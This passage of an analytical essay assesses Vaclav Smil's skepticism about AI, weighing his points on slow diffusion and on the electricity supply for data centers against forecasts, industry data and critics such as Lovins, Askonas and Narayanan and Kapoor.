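Smil's 2026 comparison with the internet weakens his own case. The internet fell short of early predictions, but it moved a large share of fraud online and changed how campaigns raise money and how voters get their news. If AI brings a "partial" transformation on that scale, his remark about society, crime and politics will have been wrong.

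### Food, steel and cement

In the Pictet essay, Smil says the world of 2024 is "just a version of the world of 1974". Steelmakers still smelt iron in blast furnaces, cement makers use rotary kilns, farmers depend on synthetic fertilizer, and large ships run on diesel engines. Companies add dozens of large new furnaces and kilns of the same kinds every year. AI has not visibly changed any of this. Some plants use it to control their processes, but no one could yet separate any effect on world figures for steel, cement or grain from ordinary improvement.

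This part of his case is sound and would surprise few people who work on AI. The strongest results of 2025 and 2026 came in mathematics and software, where people can use a better method as soon as they have it, whereas using a better method of making steel still requires a steelworks.

He may have judged AI by the wrong test, however, because by his own standards it could matter a great deal without replacing blast furnaces. In the same essay he calls small gains in efficiency the most consequential innovations of the past fifty years, because they made food, housing and goods affordable. Software that cut a kiln's fuel use by 3 percent would equal about two years of progress at his usual rate of 1 to 2 percent a year. Discussing his second priority in the webinar, he said that the food system takes about 30 percent of the world's energy and that people waste about 40 percent of the food.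 If wasted food needs as much energy as the rest, it accounts for about 12 percent of the world's energy use, and preventing a tenth of the waste would save more than 1 percent.

### The forecasts he chose to attack

The Pictet essay mainly criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Kurzweil expects the singularity by 2045, and believes that between 2029 and 2035 people who look after their health will reach a point where growing older no longer raises their yearly chance of dying. Andreessen wrote that AI "will save the world" and can improve everything we care about.

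Smil's list is a fair reply to Andreessen, who did say "everything", but it is a poor test of AI. Nuclear weapons persist because governments want them, and hunger persists largely because of poverty and war. Electricity, antibiotics and the Haber-Bosch process, which Smil ranks among the most important inventions in history, would fail the same test.

More modest forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon write most routine software, or do useful research, or that the length of task they could manage would keep doubling. Smil's essay did not address these forecasts, and the evidence since then favors them. Someone who read only his attack on Kurzweil would have formed the wrong expectation about the next two years, even if Kurzweil is wrong about immortality.

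Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes of this kind are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology and much less about the technology itself. That fits Smil and Kurzweil well, since each sees AI as another instance of a pattern he had already found in the past. But it doesn't fit narrower questions, such as whether a system can finish a day's programming, which people have tested.

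### The cartoon on the cover

Few named critics have challenged Smil's views on AI. A long, hostile profile in The Walrus attacks him over climate change and quotes the energy journalist David Roberts doing the same. It also reports that Smil had stopped giving interviews to journalists, which probably hasn't helped start a debate. In the most relevant criticism, a review of *Invention and Innovation* in American Affairs, Jon Askonas writes that airplanes and AI "were forever a decade away—until they weren't," but he gives AI only part of that one sentence.

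Askonas supports the point with the cover of Smil's book, which shows an 1829 cartoon by William Heath making fun of inventors and their investors. The cartoon includes a "Grand Vacuum Tube Direct to Bengal", which Smil uses to show how old the hyperloop idea is. But Askonas points out that engineers built almost everything else in the picture within a century, including railroads, factories, powerboats, cars, airships and airplanes. An investor in 1829 had little way of knowing that the tube was the one to avoid.

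The cartoon is weaker evidence than it looks. Steamboats, factories and a public steam railway were already running in England by 1829, so they don't count as predictions. The airplane took another 74 years, which fits Smil's main theme that technology takes a long time. One cartoon also can't show how often new ideas succeed.

Even so, a list of failed inventions cannot show which new idea will fail, and decades of broken promises about AI were poor evidence that the next one would be broken too. For example, people could learn something about IBM's product from Watson's failure, but very little about language models, which work differently.

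Askonas goes further and defends hype itself. He borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of the "hiding hand", which holds that people take on hard projects only because they underestimate the difficulty, and then become creative enough to finish them. This may well describe AI's investors. It also describes fusion, on which governments and companies spent some $200 billion between 1950 and 2020, by Smil's count, without building a working power plant. Hirschman's idea may explain why societies need optimists, but it can't be used to decide which optimists to believe.

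### Capable systems can still spread slowly

The best argument on Smil's side, which other people reached independently, is that the effects of AI will arrive slowly even if AI improves quickly.

In *The Boring Truth About AI*, Amar Bhidé, a professor of health policy at Columbia University, groups AI with technologies such as telephones and vaccines, which became useful only as many people found and fixed unforeseen problems. He notes that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion forty years after an IBM researcher wrote a first chess program. He also argues that progress should be uneven because machine learning needs reliable feedback, which means clear outcomes from a stable process, and human wishes are neither clear nor stable.

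Part of his case is out of date. He tried ChatGPT in the winter of 2022 for help with a book and found that checking for things it had made up took longer than doing the work himself, which was a reasonable complaint about that system. His point about feedback has held up better. AI has advanced most in areas with perfect feedback, such as proofs that software can check and programs that either pass their tests or don't. Kinniment and colleagues also find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the limit is not absolute.

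The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of adoption, in which people and institutions change how they work. Electric motors are the classic precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around a small motor on each machine. A hospital or court that buys an AI system may be in the same position as those early owners.

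*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes the counterargument that a capable AI system can help install itself by rewriting old software or training staff, whereas a steam engine could not help redesign the factory. Historical delays might therefore be a bad guide to how quickly AI will spread. The survey finds that current data fit either view. People have adopted AI at unprecedented speed, which suggests low barriers, but there is no clear effect on whole economies. That could mean slow diffusion, or it could be the flat start of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms reorganize before the benefits appear.

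The reply is convincing for office work that consists of documents and code, but much less convincing where clinical trials, liability rules or building permits cause the delay. Even with a more capable AI system, for example, researchers must still wait five years to find out whether a patient survives that long.

Work that AI can't automate limits how much it can speed up a project. If AI makes half the work instantaneous and the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes in half the time, and making AI better at the first half saves no more time. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished. He concludes that unless everything can be automated, "we get no acceleration at all."

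METR's findings at Anthropic count against such a strong conclusion, at least for now. People there still supervise the research and do much of it, progress has roughly doubled, and most of the increase probably comes from AI's help. But AI research is about the easiest place for AI to spread, because the people who use the tools also build them, nearly all the work happens on computers, and no regulator has to approve experiments.

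## Does electricity supply limit AI as much as he says?

A lack of electricity has delayed many data centers for training and running AI models, but there is little sign that it has held back what the models can do. Smil is right that power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than the computers they supply. He is less convincing on how much this limits AI, because developers have found other sources of power and the electricity needed for a given task falls steeply every year.

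### The argument of the webinar

In the February 2026 webinar for the Bankinter foundation, Smil began with the size of the energy system, which takes decades to change. Demand for electricity was already growing because of industry, cities and air conditioning, and AI adds to it. According to the foundation's written summary, the most cited forecasts are that the United States will need about 50 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, and the world about 100. Fifty gigawatts is roughly what 50 cities in a rich country use, if each has a million people. The new load will be concentrated in a few regions, such as the American East Coast, where it strains local grids and water supplies.

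Smil then went through the possible sources of power. Wind and solar are intermittent, and the storage needed to make their supply constant does not exist on the necessary scale. Gas turbines are the most immediate option because companies can install them in months, but there is not enough gas or spare margin for such fast growth. Small modular reactors, which are compact and meant for factory production, do not yet operate commercially in the West. He would bet nothing on fusion, because even ITER, the multinational experimental reactor, will not run fully until sometime between 2035 and 2040.

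Smil's preferred answer is to use less energy. Triple-pane windows, for example, cut a building's energy losses by 30 to 40 percent, but only 2 percent of American households have them.

All of this wording is Fundación Bankinter's. The foundation announced the talk in English, but its English summary reads like a translation from Spanish. At one point it calls nuclear fusion "the merger" (Spanish uses one word for both), so it would be unfair to hold every slip against Smil. He reportedly said that there was too little gas for the new turbines, and later that the world market had plenty. Both statements can be true, because a data center can't use gas from the world market without a pipeline.

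### How many reactors?

According to the summary, the country would have to build "thousands" of small reactors of about 50 megawatts each by 2030 to cover 50 gigawatts. The correct number is 1,000, or 2,000 to cover the 100 gigawatts for the whole world. Fifty megawatts is also near the small end of the range. The usual definition of a small reactor goes up to 300 megawatts, and at that size about 170 reactors would cover 50 gigawatts.

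Smil's conclusion about 2030 still holds after the correction. The International Energy Agency (2026), or IEA, counts 45 gigawatts of agreements between data center companies and small-reactor projects, up from 25 a year earlier, but expects the first projects to start only around 2030. The correction matters more after 2030. The United States connected roughly a hundred much larger reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, so connecting 170 small ones over two decades is conceivable, but connecting thousands is not.

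### Are his demand figures reasonable?

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers' electricity use will grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. The increase is equivalent to a constant 53 gigawatts. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts much faster growth, with American demand alone rising from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027.

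| Forecast | Place and period | Growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smil's webinar | United States, to 2030 | 50 GW | New generating capacity |
| Smil's webinar | World, to 2030 | 100 GW | New generating capacity |
| IEA | World, 2025 to 2030 | 53 GW | Average consumption |
| Goldman Sachs | United States, 2025 to 2027 | 35 GW | Power demand |

Data centers seldom use their full power capacity. If they use 70 percent of it, as Goldman Sachs assumes, the IEA's figure of 53 gigawatts of consumption would require about 76 gigawatts of capacity. Smil's world figure is about a third higher. His American figure may turn out to be too low, since Goldman's forecast would reach 70 percent of it by 2027. The forecasts differ from one another more than any of them differs from Smil's figures.

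In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Over the next year, the largest technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by another 75 percent, but the IEA left its projection almost unchanged. Its reasoning was close to Smil's, in part, because it said that shortages of equipment and grid connections make faster growth unlikely before 2030.

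Comparing growth rates alone makes the shortage look worse than it is. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports the insurance broker Howden's estimate that data centers' power demand is growing by 19 percent a year and the grid by 2 percent. But data centers accounted for only 4.1 percent of American peak summer demand in 2025, by Goldman's figures. At that rate, a year's growth in data centers adds about 0.8 percent to national peak demand, less than half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centers would absorb all of the grid's annual growth after about six years.

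Some regions will run short much sooner. Goldman's analysts see a higher risk of unreliable power in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, which may have to turn data centers away. They see only slight tightening in Texas and Georgia, where companies are building more power plants. The evidence therefore supports Smil's point about concentration better than it supports his national total. Gillett (2026) also argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has enough electricity and that the difficulty is getting it to where developers need it.

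### What power has delayed

Early in 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition would delay 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due that year. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, developers had planned at least 16 gigawatts worldwide but were building only 5.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reply that such estimates count press releases as real projects. For example, one company announced a 5-gigawatt campus with its first 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. They find that the two biggest cloud companies alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had changed its end-of-2026 forecast by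 only about 1 percent for sites that the largest technology companies build themselves.

SemiAnalysis may be too optimistic. According to SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*, SemiAnalysis forecast 21 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2026. SynMax, which also tracks construction by satellite, found that builders had not yet cleared the land for about 2 of those 21 gigawatts. Both firms sell this kind of data. Even SynMax's estimate of 14 to 16 gigawatts is far above the 8.5 that the country added in 2025 and the 6.4 it added in 2024, though it added only 2.2 in the first quarter of 2026. At 15 gigawatts a year, the United States would add 50 gigawatts of data centers in a little over three years, well before Smil's date.

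Power has held up particular projects. The clearest case is a campus in New Mexico for the software company Oracle, where permits have delayed a gas pipeline, the kind of obstacle Smil has described throughout his career. The developers planned to avoid the grid by burning gas on site in two separate plants, each just under the pollution limit that triggers a stricter permit. State officials doubted that the plants would stay under it. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

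Other delays had little to do with electricity. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the cooling units took longer than putting up the building. The IEA also reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Analysts estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027, so chips may limit construction about as much as power does. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also reports a shortage of skilled labor. Politics may become the larger problem. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia judged that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

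### Ways around the grid

A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, so developers have looked for substitutes, most commonly private gas plants. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects. A data center that relies on its own plant cannot draw on other power stations when that plant fails, so it has to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it normally needs. New turbines can take about five years to arrive, so Smil's "months" applies only to a developer who already has one.

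Batteries solve a narrower problem by absorbing swings in an AI data center's load, which can change by more than half within a second. The IEA expects data centers to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Some grid operators also offer a faster connection to data centers that agree to cut their use when power is short. This makes better use of existing power plants, because a grid built for the hottest afternoon of the year has spare capacity at most other times.

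The gas plants support Smil's warning that fossil fuels will power AI's growth. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that if companies build and run all the on-site gas plants announced in the United States, the plants will add emissions equal to 10 percent of the power sector's 2025 total.

### The case for renewables

The physicist Amory Lovins, who has argued for energy efficiency since the 1970s, made nearly the opposite case about supply nine months before the webinar. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, points out that solar, wind and storage make up 93 percent of the generating capacity that the United States is adding in 2025. Gas turbines are sold out for more than the next six years, and the world adds as much renewable capacity in two days as nuclear capacity in a year. He proposes building solar and wind next to underused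 gas plants, which already have grid connections, and putting the data centers there too.

Capacity figures overstate how much electricity renewables generate, since solar panels in the United States produce about a quarter of their maximum on average and batteries produce nothing. Still, a rough calculation suggests that cost is not the obstacle. Supplying a constant gigawatt would take about 4 gigawatts of panels, which cost about $4 billion at $1 a watt. Fourteen hours of storage would cost another $1.6 billion at 2024 battery prices, or perhaps twice that with installation. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so solar power and one night's storage would add less than a fifth to that cost.

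However, the panels would cover something like 100 square kilometers, and getting through a cloudy week would take much more storage or a backup gas plant. BloombergNEF finds that renewables have played an "extremely limited role" in on-site power because they take more land than gas and operators cannot turn them up on demand. Smil's objection to intermittent power therefore fits what developers build on their own sites, but Lovins is right that most new grid supply comes from the sources Smil discounts.

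Lovins is as skeptical as Smil about projected electricity demand. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, and investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. Lovins expects that developers will never build many of their proposed data centers. The queue of requests for power in Texas supports his view. By April 2026 large users had asked for more than 410 gigawatts on a grid whose record peak is about 85 gigawatts, and Knuhtsen and colleagues count 311 gigawatts of those requests as phantom demand.

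So far, there is less evidence for his suggestion that the completed data centers might stand idle. AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA, and Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that vacancy in the main markets fell to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026.

Lovins and Smil also agree that saving energy is better than producing more. But savings help a data center only if they free up electricity on the same grid. Lovins gives a good example from Texas, where drafty, electrically heated homes helped bring down the grid in the 2021 winter storm. Better windows in a gas-heated house in Canada would not free up electricity for data centers in Virginia. Smil says that governments rarely try to reduce consumption, so he does not expect them to adopt the approach he prefers.

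### From electricity to ability

A power shortage most directly limits the number of data centers, which affects how many people can use AI and what they pay for it. It limits the largest training runs less. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, according to Gillett. Running it at full power for 90 days would take about 2.6 terawatt-hours, or half a percent of the electricity the world's data centers used in 2025. A company that is short of power can still train its biggest model by cutting other uses, as long as it has a large enough site or can link several. Delays at a few giant campuses therefore matter more for training than a country's total electricity supply.

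The ability of the models depends on electricity even less directly. As a rough formula, the useful computation in a training run is

power × time × operations per unit of energy × efficiency of the method.

The amount of useful work AI can do depends on its efficiency as well as its electricity supply. Suppose that each year chips perform 30 percent more operations per unit of energy and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result. The same power supply then does 2.6 times as much useful work after one year and nearly 18 times as much after three.

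Those rates are only an illustration, but the measured gains in running models are larger. Lovins estimates that efficiency quadruples roughly every year, and the IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. If the energy per task fell tenfold, they could run about fifteen times as many tasks of the same kind as the year before.

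However, people are turning to AI tasks that use more energy. Generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer, which is why total consumption keeps rising. Developers also use efficiency gains to build larger models, so a company with more electricity keeps an advantage over an equally skilled rival. Researchers need electricity too, for the experiments that help them find better methods. A long shortage would probably slow AI's improvement, but it would not set a limit on how capable AI could become.

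Smil concedes part of this. When the webinar's host asked how much of AI's growing energy use was inevitable, he answered that electronics always improve and that training and running models will be more efficient in five or ten years, by an amount nobody knows. He warned against projecting present demand forward linearly and considered a significant fraction of the demand hype. If much of it is hype, the country will not need all 50 gigawatts and the shortage will be milder than he suggests. Real demand, however, would mean that AI is more useful than he has allowed.
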